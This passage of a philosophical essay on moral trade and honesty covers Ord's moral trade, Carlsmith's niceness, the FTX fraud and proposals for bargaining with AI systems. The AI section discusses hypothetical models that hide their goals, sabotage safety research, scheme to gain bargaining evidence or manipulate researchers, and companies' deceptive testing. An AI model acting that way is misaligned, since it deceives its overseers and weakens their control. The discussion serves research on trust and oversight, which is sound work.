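In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to help the poor. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he likes many vegetarian dishes and eats meat mostly for convenience. Victoria gives about $100 a year to poverty charities and cares less about the poor than about animals. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will start giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty.

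Suppose Victoria earns $50,000, so the trade brings the poor an extra $400 a year. Paul minds giving up meat as much as he would mind the poor losing $100, so his net gain is equivalent to the poor receiving $300. Victoria thinks a dollar given to the poor does half as much good as a dollar she keeps, so donating the $400 costs her the equivalent of $200. If she values Paul's vegetarianism at $1,000, her net gain is $800. The trade leaves both better off by their own standards without either having to change the other's mind.

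The trade is also a prisoner's dilemma. With Victoria's gain first in each pair, the possible results are:

| | Paul gives up meat | Paul secretly eats meat |
|---|---|---|
| **Victoria donates** | 800, 300 | −200, 400 |
| **Victoria secretly doesn't donate** | 1,000, −100 | 0, 0 |

Trade is possible even between direct opponents. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Both also approve of the anti-poverty charity Oxfam. If they send the $2,000 there instead, neither campaign loses ground to the other and the poor gain. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, the two original donations together are worth as much to each of them as $500 for their own campaign. Each should therefore accept the trade if they think a dollar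 for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign. Someone who thinks gun policy matters ten times as much as poverty should refuse, but they could still make a trade like Victoria's, in which each side directly provides what the other wants.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. A greengrocer hands over the apples while the customer is standing there, but Victoria isn't present at most of Paul's meals. Paul and Victoria could check on each other, for instance by asking for donation receipts, and end the arrangement if they find cheating. This turns a single prisoner's dilemma into a repeated one. They could also each deposit money that they would lose by cheating. Cheating is worth the equivalent of $100 to Paul, so if it had a 5 percent chance of being discovered, his deposit would have to be more than $2,000.

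Victoria must also trust that Paul wasn't going to give up meat anyway, which Ord calls *counterfactual trust*. Paul can't prove this with a receipt, and he may not know it himself. Ord thinks that contract law can't help, and that the problem gets worse the longer a deal lasts. Short deals between friends, or between people with a reputation for honesty, are therefore the easiest to make.

Some people have traded with little assurance that the other side would comply. Before the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. According to Ord, thousands of people could post offers on these sites. Because the ballot is secret, each voter had to rely almost entirely on the other's promise, and nobody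 knows how many people voted as they had agreed.

Ord adds in a note that trust may be especially difficult for consequentialists. If nothing enforces a deal and breaking it would not damage anyone's reputation, most forms of consequentialism imply that it is *wrong* to carry it out. Suppose Paul has already spent a year without meat, and Victoria could secretly send her $400 to an animal charity instead. If she is certain that animals matter far more, her theory requires her to break her word. Paul can foresee this, so the more devoted she is to her cause, the less reason he has to trade with her. Someone who thinks that breaking promises is always wrong would be a safer partner. Moral trade therefore gives an agent who is certain of its cause good reasons to make bargains and to help build institutions that enforce them, but no reason to keep an unenforceable bargain after the other side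 has delivered, which is the hitchhiker's problem again.

### Respecting agents who want something else

So far, Mira has treated Tomas's goals only as facts that affect how many animals she can spare. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) that this attitude is a mistake. "Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser. Carlsmith worries that people who discuss such agents come to think of humans as maximisers too, of happiness or beauty instead of paperclips. He thinks decent people also differ from Clippy in how they treat agents with different goals.

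Carlsmith calls this difference "niceness", and it includes giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. If an alien doesn't want to die, that is a reason not to kill it, even if its death would free up resources for something better. Carlsmith doesn't think all preferences count equally, or that a good person would simply satisfy as many as possible. He rejects that view partly because it would give weight to what sadists want.

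Niceness also includes respect for boundaries, such as people's bodies, property and freedom to run their own lives. Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips and keep boxes of them in their gardens. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but in a liberal society they have no right to take the boxes and sell them for a better cause. He distinguishes between defending oneself against an aggressor, competing fairly with somebody who has different values, and becoming an aggressor to get more of what one values. Knowing that another agent has worse goals is not enough to justify becoming an aggressor.

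Carlsmith also thinks tolerance has practical benefits. It avoids the damage of conflict and makes a society more attractive to live and work in. Many European scientists worked on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis, and he thinks this was partly because American society was nicer. But these benefits are largest when the parties have roughly equal power. An agent strong enough to take what it wants might do without them, so he doesn't base his argument on them alone.

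Giving weight to the other side's preferences does little to settle Yudkowsky's case, since it seems absurd that a machine's desire for two paperclips could outweigh a billion lives. The machine's claim is weaker still because it feels nothing, although Carlsmith is unusually open to respecting agents that aren't conscious. Boundaries may matter more. If the two sides had agreed how to divide substance S, then seizing more would be theft. Carlsmith observes that people often justify crossing one boundary by the need to stop somebody from crossing another, but that justification doesn't apply here because the threat is a disease, not an aggressor. Still, many people who take property seriously would steal medicine to save one life, let alone a billion. Carlsmith doesn't claim to have a complete theory of when crossing a boundary is justified, and he admits that the details are very difficult.

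Carlsmith's view also has limits when nobody crosses a boundary. Suppose the paperclip enthusiasts become so rich and numerous by honest means that nearly all of the future's resources go into paperclips, although everyone else still has plenty of room to live as they like. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. He thinks people who love joy and beauty could compete hard to prevent it, but not with the kind of violence they may use against an invader.

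Mira's case is easier than the paperclip case, because half of the fund belongs to Tomas and she has promised not to take it. On Carlsmith's view, she has a reason to leave his half alone even if Tomas reasons nothing like her and would never find out. She can be certain that sparing an animal matters more than teaching a child without thinking that she may take his money. But Carlsmith is asking people who already care how they treat others to keep caring when they are sure they are right. If Mira values only the number of animals spared, his argument gives her no reason to stop at half.

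## Promises between people and AI systems with different goals

Some researchers want AI companies to make bargains with AI systems like the invented one between Mira and Tomas. Developers train these systems on huge amounts of text and feedback instead of writing their goals down, so a system could end up with goals that nobody chose. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, proposes offering such a system payment for its help. The system would help now, and the company would pay later, when it no longer needed the help. The system would then be in the position of Parfit's driver, who must decide whether a stranger will pay her once he is home.

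### What each side could gain

The plan is for a system that hides its own ambitious goals but has almost no chance of taking control of the world. Its developers will soon replace it with a more capable system, which may have different goals again. The current system could tell the developers its real goals, or stop sabotaging the safety research they have asked it to do. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation that serves the system's interests, for instance by supporting a cause it favours. Most of the money would stay invested until people could check whether the system had done what it promised.

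Suppose each side's utility is the percentage of the world's future resources that it controls. Without a deal, people have an 80 percent chance of keeping everything, a later AI system has a 19 percent chance of taking everything, and the present system has a 1 percent chance. With the present system's help, people's chance rises to 90 percent. In return, they promise the system 5 percent of the resources if they stay in control. The system's expected utility then rises from 1 to 4.5, and people's rises from 80 to 85.5.

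But after the system has helped, people can expect 90 if they break the promise. Knowing this, the system should accept only if it thinks they are at least 22 percent likely to keep their word, since 22 percent of 4.5 is about 1. People could offer more to make up for weak trust, although Redwood Research notes that an implausibly high offer may be less credible. A system with a 40 percent chance of taking control would want more than 44 percent of the future even if it trusted them completely. Deals therefore look most promising with systems that are weaker or whose wishes are easy to satisfy.

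The AI system might cheat too. People can partly protect themselves by buying things they can check immediately, such as a demonstration of an ability that the system had hidden. They can also delay payment until they have better ways to judge its work, but the longer they delay, the more the system has to trust them.

### Why the system might not believe the offer

Parfit's driver can judge the traveller's promise by looking at his face, but an AI system gets nearly all its information from the party making the promise, or from sources that party can control. Its developers choose what it learns from, can show it forged documents, and can erase its memory of a negotiation, and no law stops them from defrauding it.

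Researchers also routinely place AI systems in made-up situations to see how they behave. Suppose a system cannot tell real offers from staged ones, and knows that researchers stage 99 for every real one. It should give any offer a 1 percent chance of being real, far below the 22 percent it needs. Even if the company always paid on real offers, the deal would fail once there were more than about three staged offers for each real one. Researchers may learn something useful from each staged offer, but each one also makes later real offers less believable.

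### Finnveden's three policies

Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, argues in *Being honest with AIs* (August 2025) that companies should decide when they will be honest with AI systems, announce this publicly and build a record of keeping to it. He suggests three policies, which companies could adopt separately or together.

Under *no deception about deals*, a company would not lie to AI systems in situations where it may one day need to make a real bargain with them, or stage fake versions of those situations. Finnveden's examples of such situations include paying a system to disclose its goals, asking whether it consents to how people use it, and promising to keep what it says confidential.

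It is hard to say exactly which situations the rule covers. Finnveden thinks one experiment in a paper on "sleeper agents" broke it, because the experiment closely resembled a real negotiation and the researchers did not follow through when the model confessed. He is less troubled by a study that asked models whether they would run a political party's campaign messaging for a seven-figure salary, since current models probably realise the question is hypothetical. He would object if researchers made the offer believable and said the developer approved of it, but he isn't sure about a case where the model believed the party was acting against the developer's wishes. He considered a more precise rule against falsely persuading a system that it will benefit from helping its developers or humanity, but this might rule out much harmless research, because so many ordinary situations involve mutual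 benefit.

The *honesty string* is a reserved phrase, and whenever the company includes it in text it shows an AI system, everything the company tells the system in that text must be true. The company would remove the phrase from outside users' messages so they couldn't use it to lie. Some people have suggested a cryptographic signature instead, but Finnveden knows of no way for a language model to check one without outside tools, and the company could tamper with those tools.

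Under *compensation*, the company could still deceive the system but would promise to make up for the harm. Suppose a fake offer leads a system to admit that it has hidden goals, and the company then withdraws the system from use. If the system had wanted to stay in use, the company would owe it something for the loss. Finnveden would cap the compensation at the benefit people received, so if the system lost 20 by confessing and people gained 10, it would get at most 10. The company would keep the records needed to calculate the amount later.

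If a system believed this promise, it could treat a doubtful offer almost as if it were real. But a system that doubts the company will pay what it offered has much the same reason to doubt the company will pay compensation. The promise is also worthless to a system that cares only about the next year.

All three policies are narrow because Finnveden doesn't want companies to give up deceptive testing. He would also let them teach systems false information about how to build weapons, so that criminals can't get real instructions from the systems. He points out that a company could tell a system that some of what it has learned about such subjects is false, without saying which parts. This would leave the system uncertain, but he wouldn't call it deceived.

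A narrow promise is easier to keep than a promise never to lie, and therefore easier to believe. But the AI system must know when the promise applies. If it has learned that researchers often invent companies, documents and conversations, it may suspect they invented the honesty policy too. Finnveden hopes public commitments will help, because future systems will learn from years of online discussion that would be hard to fake. He also wants researchers to stop staging fake deals now, without waiting for companies to adopt a policy.

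### A draft that a company could sign

*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, turns these ideas into a policy for an imaginary company called MAGMA. Finnveden worked on the draft with Mia Taylor and Max Dalton. The policy replaces the honesty string with a pair of tags around a statement. MAGMA commits not to intentionally deceive an AI system with anything between the tags.

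There are two exceptions. First, false statements may appear between the tags in the text used for pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of writing. This lets the model see real discussions of the tags, including ones in which people say false things. Second, MAGMA may put lies between the tags when it tests a model that must behave safely whatever anyone tells it, but only if MAGMA can't filter the tags out of the model's inputs and has first trained the model not to treat them as a sign of truth.

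Only a few authorised employees could use the tags, and a compliance officer would review every known use and publish a quarterly report. MAGMA would also promise not to remove evidence of its violations from the training data, which is sensible because a clean record would mean little if the company had edited it.

For offers without tags, the draft treats models differently according to what they know. A model that understands the policy can notice that the tags are missing, so the draft doesn't ban all false offers to it. But some experiments use models that have never heard of the policy or that believe they are human. MAGMA would commit not to make deceptive offers of cooperation to these models, again except those that must withstand any input.

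Some of the commitments are stronger than others. MAGMA "commits" not to lie between the tags but only "intends" to compensate systems for harm, and only if it can do so without significantly harming its other interests. It would save the models it has released, and records of the experiments in which it deceived them, so that it could compensate them later. The draft doesn't specify how binding each part is or how the company could change it, and a real policy would need to state both.

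Forethought explains this caution as a response to a dilemma. A company that promised too much might later break its word and damage the trust it was trying to build, while one that promised too little might lead its staff to think that everything else was allowed. This is a good reason not to rush into strong promises, but the compensation clause is still weak. It lets the company decide, after it has received the help, whether paying would cost too much, so even Hobbes's Foole, who keeps his word only when it benefits him, could sign it without changing his plans.

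No company appears to have adopted this draft or a similar honesty policy by October 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made commitments about models it retires, partly in case they have experiences that matter morally. Those commitments don't cover when the company will tell its models the truth.

### Making the payment believable

A company that makes an AI system an honest offer may still not pay, and the system can't sue because it has no legal personhood. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggests that the company sign contracts with people the system trusts. Each of these people would publicly recommend that AI systems work for the company, and the company would owe them money if the system kept its side of the deal and its plans for the money were acceptable. They would then promise to spend the money as the system asked.

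Suppose a company signs contracts with ten people for $1 million each. If it refuses to pay, each of them can sue. But nobody can force them to honour their promises to the AI system, so each is in the same position as the bicycle seller. If one keeps the money, the system still gets $9 million worth of what it wants. Nardo's list of sixteen people whom a system might trust includes Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith. Nardo later wrote that most of the credibility would probably come from particular people's record of keeping promises, and little from the legal mechanism.

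One commenter suggested giving the money to an independent agent at the start, so that the trusted people would only judge whether the system had earned it. This removes their temptation to keep the money, but the company has to put it up sooner. Redwood Research has a related plan for a foundation whose trustees would represent AI systems and be chosen partly because they cared about the foundation's purpose. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, would go further and let AI systems own property and make contracts themselves, as corporations do.

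None of these arrangements helps if the AI system thinks the contract is a forgery. Nardo agrees that this is a big problem and has no clever solution. A video call with a trusted person would be harder to fake than an email from them, so a system with richer contact with the outside world would have better evidence about whether a contract is real.

If a company cheated one AI system, later systems might read about it and refuse to deal with the company. This is Hobbes's argument about allies, and it gives the company a selfish reason to pay for as long as it expects to need more deals. But the largest payments would fall due only after the world had become stable. By then, people might have trustworthy AI systems that did the same work for nothing, in which case the company would no longer have that reason to pay. Small, immediate payments avoid this problem, but they are only weak evidence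 that the company would keep a much larger promise decades later.

### Doubts about the whole idea

Some objections would remain even if everyone involved were honest. A company can give away its own money, but the 5 percent of the future in the earlier example doesn't belong to it. Governments might refuse to honour such a promise, and later generations never agreed to it.

It is also unclear who would be making the deal on the AI side. A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, most without access to what the others have said. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, raises the question of whether a bargain with one copy would bind the rest. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal, so that every copy would have the information. But a copy trained this way may still not act on the promise,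 particularly if the model behaves as though it had different goals in different conversations.

Alexa Pan, who studies deals between people and AI systems at Redwood Research, told Transformer that it needn't matter whether the systems want anything if they act as though they can make deals. A company could then find out what to offer a system in return by seeing what changes its behaviour. This is enough for a simple exchange in which the system does something useful straight away. A promise about the distant future is harder to rely on, because the company would need to know that the system's apparent goals would last.

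Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, tried a small deal with the model Claude 3 Opus. It could object to tasks instead of deceiving them about its disagreement, and in some versions they also offered up to $4,000 for causes it chose. The model accepted the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and they donated the $4,000. But offering money had no more effect than letting the model take its objections to Fish, so the experiment doesn't show that payment motivates AI systems. The model may have cared about being heard, or may simply have responded to being asked.

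Finnveden thinks the donation set a good precedent, but he points out that the model still received false information about its situation, including how Anthropic was training it. He wishes the researchers had told the model that they would keep these particular commitments, but that other things it had been told might be untrue. Fish did explain the full situation when the model asked for more information.

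Payment could also encourage the wrong behaviour. If a company offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a system has schemed against it, the system might scheme so that it has evidence to sell. Finnveden's compensation rule would reduce this risk if it covered only help that left people better off overall, but people would have to know what the system would have done without the offer. Ord's vegetarian has the same difficulty when she wonders whether her friend was going to give up meat anyway.

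Stephen Fowler, commenting on Nardo's proposal, worries that bargaining would give AI systems a new way to manipulate people. Researchers who felt they owed a system something might start negotiating with it on their own. He also thinks something has gone badly wrong if safety depends on bribing a machine. Another commenter replied that things have already gone wrong, and that people should limit the damage. Both can be right, since a deal could be worse than having a trustworthy system but better than no deal. Fowler's concern about manipulation is harder to answer, and is a reason to let only an accountable institution make such promises.

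### The honesty that Anthropic asks of Claude

Companies must also decide how honest they want AI systems to be with people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Carlsmith wrote significant parts.

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but honesty is nearly an exception. They want Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". It shouldn't even tell white lies, such as saying it loves a present it dislikes. They want honesty to work much like the "hard constraints", which Claude must never break, though they don't make it one of them. Claude is therefore not supposed to consider, case by case, whether a lie would do more good than the truth.

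Claude may still choose what to say. If someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have saved it. It can point out that things look clearer in hindsight, and that their grief shows how much they cared. Writing a persuasive essay or playing a character on request doesn't count as lying, because both Claude and the user know it isn't giving its own view.

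Askell and Carlsmith argue for honesty partly because it is central to human ethics and partly because of Claude's unusual position. As AI systems become more capable and influential, people will need to be able to trust what these systems tell them. Claude also talks with so many people that it is in an unusually repeated game, where a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in many others. Suppose white lies would please 1,000 people by 1 unit each, but knowing that Claude tells them would make its praise worth 0.01 units less to each of a million others. The lies would do 1,000 units of good and 10,000 units of harm.

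This is mostly an argument from consequences, but it supports a general policy rather than a fresh calculation in every conversation. Smart would ask why Claude shouldn't lie when it is certain that a lie would do more good and that nobody would find out. A possible answer comes from Askell and Carlsmith, who think firm rules in general make most sense when mistakes have severe consequences, when individual judgement may be unreliable, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. Someone who wanted Claude to lie could invent a story in which lying saved a life, and Claude usually can't check such stories. This is a good reason for a firm rule, although it wouldn't satisfy Smart in a case where Claude could be certain.

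If the training works, Claude will value honesty and won't need payment to tell the truth. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and deals like those Finnveden proposes are meant for systems whose training has failed more seriously.

Anthropic also lists things it will do for Claude in return, such as explaining its reasoning and telling Claude what it needs to know about its situation. The promise to tell Claude what it needs to know is looser than the standard Anthropic sets for Claude, because Anthropic decides what Claude needs to know, while Claude is supposed to avoid creating false impressions even with technically true statements. The difference is understandable while researchers still rely on deceptive tests, but it gives Claude less reason to trust Anthropic's statements than Anthropic wants people to have for trusting Claude's.

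## FTX: a utilitarian who rejected the rules against lying and stealing

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, apparently thought that people should judge each possible lie by its consequences, which Anthropic doesn't want Claude to do. He said he was getting rich to give the money away. In November 2023 a jury in New York convicted him of a multibillion-dollar fraud. Critics of utilitarianism often cite his case, though it is uncertain how much his ethical views contributed to the crime.

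### What happened at FTX

Customers deposited money and cryptocurrency with FTX to trade. Bankman-Fried also controlled a hedge fund, Alameda Research, which Caroline Ellison helped to run from 2021. According to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts*, she told the jury that Alameda had obtained about $14 billion of FTX customers' assets and later repaid some of it. The money went into trading, investments, political donations, loans to insiders and repayments to Alameda's own lenders.

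Cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022, and the lenders began asking for their money back. *Sam Bankman-Fried played by his own rules, Caroline Ellison testifies* (Godoy and Cohen, 2023) reports that Ellison said Bankman-Fried told her to falsify Alameda's balance sheets. The lenders therefore didn't see that Alameda had borrowed about $10 billion from FTX customers. In November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. Bankman-Fried announced on Twitter that FTX was "fine", but it was bankrupt within days.

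The court found that customers had lost more than $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* (2026). In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, concluding, according to AP (2026), that he had reassured customers while transferring billions of dollars for his own use. He petitioned the Supreme Court in September, and the petition was still pending in late 2026, according to MEAWW's *Where is Caroline Ellison now?* He maintains his innocence and told The Economist, in *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts* (2026), that FTX was a legitimate business that suffered a bank run.

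Bankman-Fried argues in his petition that FTX always had enough assets to repay its customers and has now repaid them with interest. But it repaid them at November 2022 prices. Someone who had kept one bitcoin there was owed about $17,000 plus interest, and by the time large repayments began in 2025, a bitcoin cost around $100,000. The appeals court rejected his argument because a person can commit fraud without intending anyone to end up poorer, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). Morally, too, a man who secretly bets his neighbour's savings and wins has still deceived the neighbour and exposed him to a risk he never accepted.

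### What Ellison said about his ethics

In October 2023 Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and cared only about doing the greatest good for the greatest number. She said he believed that attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism didn't work. If so, he knew some of the arguments for such rules and rejected them. Godoy and Cohen also report her saying that being around this attitude gradually made her more comfortable doing things she knew were wrong.

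Ellison was a cooperating witness who had pleaded guilty and hoped for a shorter sentence. She received two years. Bankman-Fried's lawyer warned the jury that such witnesses might be giving a sinister meaning to decisions they had agreed with at the time. She also had a reason to emphasise his influence, because it made her own conduct easier to understand. But Judge Kaplan said at her sentencing that he had not found a single inconsistency in her evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Caroline Ellison?* (2026). A blog that Bankman-Fried wrote as a student in 2012 also supports her. In it, years before he had a company to promote or a crime to explain, he described himself as an act-utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham.

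Days after FTX collapsed, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked Sam Bankman-Fried in private messages whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that a lot of it was, though not all. When Piper reminded him that he had once advised against doing unethical things for a good cause, he dismissed that advice as untrue. Many readers concluded that he had never cared about doing good, but he may have been sincere about utilitarianism and feigned his respect for ordinary rules. He was in serious trouble and typing late at night, so a few short messages are weak evidence of what he believed.

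### The coin flip

Ellison also said Bankman-Fried would be happy to flip a coin that destroyed the world if it came up tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good. Her account is believable because he had said something similar in public. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him on a podcast about a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 percent chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, with some caveats, and did not rule out playing repeatedly.

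Suppose that heads makes the world 2.1 times as good and tails ends it. One flip has an expected value of

0.5 × 2.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.05

times the present value of the world, so an agent that maximises expected value flips. If the world survives, the same calculation favours another flip. Ten flips have an expected value of 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.6. But the world survives only if all ten come up heads, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. In that one case it is about 1,668 times as good as before, and in the other 1,023 there is nothing left. With Cowen's numbers, ten rounds have an expected value of about 1.2 and a survival chance of about 1 in 840.

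People usually refuse to bet their savings on a coin flip because doubling their money would help them less than losing it would hurt them. That reason doesn't apply here, because "twice as good" already measures value rather than money. A utilitarian who refuses the flips has to deny either that the world could keep getting better without limit or that expected value is always the right guide when the chance of success is tiny. Both positions are respectable, and act-utilitarianism alone doesn't settle how to choose between acts with uncertain consequences.

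The coin is also relevant to honesty, because Bankman-Fried could bet customers' deposits on it only if they didn't know. He argued that people who give their money away should be nearly neutral about risk, since the last billion can help strangers almost as much as the first. Suppose he stakes $8 billion of deposits on a coin that returns 2.1 times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. The expected gain for charity is $400 million. But a customer with her life savings on the exchange faces a 50 percent chance of ruin, and any winnings go to someone else's cause, so few customers would agree to the bet.

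### How much one fraud can show

If Bankman-Fried's ethics were a front, he was much like Hume's knave, and we learn from his case only that a fraudster may find it useful to look altruistic. If he was sincere, we learn that a person can believe in utilitarianism and use it to excuse a fraud. His case doesn't show that utilitarians commit fraud more often than other people. Others have committed fraud without much of a moral theory, including Bernard Madoff, who stole billions.

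A rough calculation indicates how strong the evidence is. Suppose 50 utilitarians run large companies, and one company head in 1,000 commits an enormous fraud. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is about 5 percent. If utilitarians were five times as likely as others to commit fraud, it would be about 22 percent. Someone who gave this second possibility a 10 percent chance should therefore raise it to about a third after one case. This probably overstates the evidence, because commentators looked for an explanation in Bankman-Fried's beliefs after he had committed a fraud, and they could have found one whatever he believed.

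The case also does not show that utilitarianism is false. A utilitarian can say that Bankman-Fried miscalculated and that his fraud was wrong by utilitarian standards, since it took billions of dollars from customers and destroyed a large source of charitable money. Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several effective altruism projects, later agreed to return about $27 million it had received from FTX. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had encouraged Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn money for charity, wrote after the collapse that effective altruists should firmly reject the idea that the ends justify the means.

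This defence is fair, but a person who follows a theory has to do the calculating. If intelligent people can easily miscalculate in their own favour, a utilitarian needs some protection against doing so. The usual protection is to follow rules against lying and stealing, which Bankman-Fried had reportedly rejected.

### Tomasik's reasons for altruists to be honest

On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues against what he considers a naive utilitarian view that altruists should sometimes lie to advance their cause. He gives about a dozen reasons to be honest that don't depend on lying being wrong in itself.

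An altruist who lies has more to lose from exposure than a selfish liar does. Someone who lies for his own profit risks punishment and his own reputation, but an advocate who lies may also discredit everybody who works for the same cause. Suppose a lie gains 10 units of utility, the liar would lose 20 if exposed, and the chance of exposure is 3 percent. A selfish liar expects to gain 10 − 0.6 = 9.4. If exposure would also do 500 units of harm to the liar's cause, an altruist expects to lose 15.6 − 10 = 5.6.

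Another reason concerns high-stakes promises and warnings. Tomasik quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that if someone is honest in ordinary life but would lie if the fate of the world were at stake, people who can guess this will stop believing her when she most needs them to. An altruist with a very important cause is especially likely to be in this position, much like Victoria, whose devotion to animals made her a risky partner for Paul.

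Honesty about failures can also build trust. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has a page about its own mistakes, including a 2007 scandal in which it promoted itself online while hiding who was behind the posts. Readers may reasonably think that an organisation willing to publish this is not hiding much worse. Honest people also need to remember only one version of events, and they find it easier to cooperate with the many people whose religion or moral outlook forbids lying. Tomasik adds that surveillance and better lie detectors may make secrets harder to keep, though he admits the point about lie detectors is speculative.

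Most of these reasons depend on what others find out or can guess, but Tomasik gives one that also applies to a perfectly secret lie. Suppose a campaigner is 90 percent sure that a policy will reduce suffering. She values it at 10 if she is right and −30 if she is wrong, so its expected value is 9 − 3 = 6. Most of the public opposes it, and she is tempted to mislead them. But they may have noticed a problem that she missed. If a candid discussion would lower her confidence to 70 percent, the expected value would fall to 7 − 9 = −2, and she would be glad that they had stopped her. Deceiving them removes this check on her mistakes. As Tomasik notes, the argument is weaker if they oppose the policy because their values differ from hers, since they may then know the same facts and still disagree.

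He also considers the objection that lying is so common that it must serve people well. He replies that honesty is more useful to people who deal with the same people repeatedly, face close scrutiny or want to change the world by persuading others. Many charities and campaigners fit this description, but he accepts that his reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

### Why a person might misjudge the exceptions

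Tomasik's reasons weigh against lying in most cases, but a utilitarian can accept them and still look for exceptions. In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people should refuse to do some things even when those things seem right. If someone concludes that she ought to murder an innocent person who has helped her, she is far more likely to have made a mistake than to be right.

How much harm a mistake would do matters as well as how likely it is. Suppose a fraud for charity does 10 units of good if it really is an exception to the rule against fraud, and 200 units of harm if it isn't. Committing it is worthwhile only if the chance that it is an exception exceeds 200/210, or about 95 percent. Someone who is right about nine apparent exceptions in ten has excellent judgement but falls short of that threshold, so they should still refuse.

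Such errors are also unlikely to be random. Yudkowsky thinks evolution has made people prone to believe sincerely that they should have more power for everyone's good, and then to use that power for themselves. If he is right, a founder who stands to gain from a fraud should trust a calculation that favours the fraud less than one that opposes it. Ellison's remark about growing more comfortable with wrongdoing suggests that each exception can also make the next one easier to accept, so a person's judgement may get worse the more she relies on it.

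In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the British philosopher R. M. Hare addresses this difficulty by separating two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, that they learned early and feel guilty about breaking. At the critical level, they ask what would have the best consequences, and use the answer to decide which principles to teach and what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagines an "archangel" with perfect knowledge, unlimited speed of thought and no bias towards himself, who would not need the intuitive level. Hare argues that humans should stay at the intuitive level most of the time, because they fall far short of the archangel and tend to invent reasons under pressure why their own case is special.

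Unlike rule-consequentialists, Hare thinks that the right act is the one the archangel would choose, and that people are more likely to choose it by sticking to their principles than by trying to think like archangels. Bernard Williams objected that this is psychologically unstable. Someone who sees her loyalty to the truth as a means to good results has a motive to set it aside whenever it seems not to produce them. Hare can answer that she should be very reluctant to do so, and that a good upbringing helps instill this reluctance. But his theory allows people to think critically in unusual situations, and the head of an exchange about to collapse will probably believe he is in one.

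In *You Can Handle the Truth* (2018), Emma Levine and Taya Cohen asked some participants to be completely honest in every conversation for three days and asked others to predict how this would feel. The honest participants enjoyed it more, and felt closer to other people, than the others had predicted. Someone who lies to avoid an awkward conversation may be overestimating how bad the truth would be. The study only covered everyday conversations, though, and doesn't show that people misjudge the benefits of a large fraud.

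Levine and three colleagues studied unconditional honesty more directly in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (2023). In six studies with about 3,500 people, participants trusted a speaker who said that lying is never acceptable more than one who said that it sometimes is. They did so even when the first speaker had been caught lying and the second had acted as he said he would. This supports the idea that firm rules earn trust, but a knave could earn the same trust by announcing a firm rule and breaking it.

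### Choosing as if everyone would know

In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), the computer scientist Paul Christiano describes a test that a consequentialist can use without treating any rule as sacred. He still compares the consequences of each possible act, but he pretends that choosing an act causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who would choose it.

Suppose that breaking a promise to a friend would gain him 10, and that her trust was worth 50 to him. If there is only a 1 percent chance that she finds out, an ordinary calculation gives 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 in favour of breaking it. Under Christiano's rule he counts the whole cost of her having known in advance that he would break it, which gives

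10 − 50 = −40

so he keeps the promise. He does this even if she has already trusted him and he has already had the benefit, because he imagines the situation in which she never trusted him at all. The rule therefore recommends paying Parfit's driver, and Christiano connects it with updateless decision theory. It would also have condemned the fraud at FTX. If customers had known that Bankman-Fried was the kind of person who would pass their deposits to his hedge fund, few of them would have made any.

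The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought it could be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, because secrecy prevents the bad effects of other people learning from the example. Christiano has to explain why a consequentialist should ignore such a large difference in consequences.

Christiano answers that what he pretends is usually close to the truth. People form expectations about someone from past dealings, reputation, experience with similar people, reasoning about what he would do, and signs in his face and voice. The person's real character affects nearly all of these, and lying today affects what people will think of him later. His choice is also evidence about how similar people choose, and about what others concluded when they tried to work out how he thinks. Christiano admits that some of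 this matters only to people who accept a theory like updateless decision theory.

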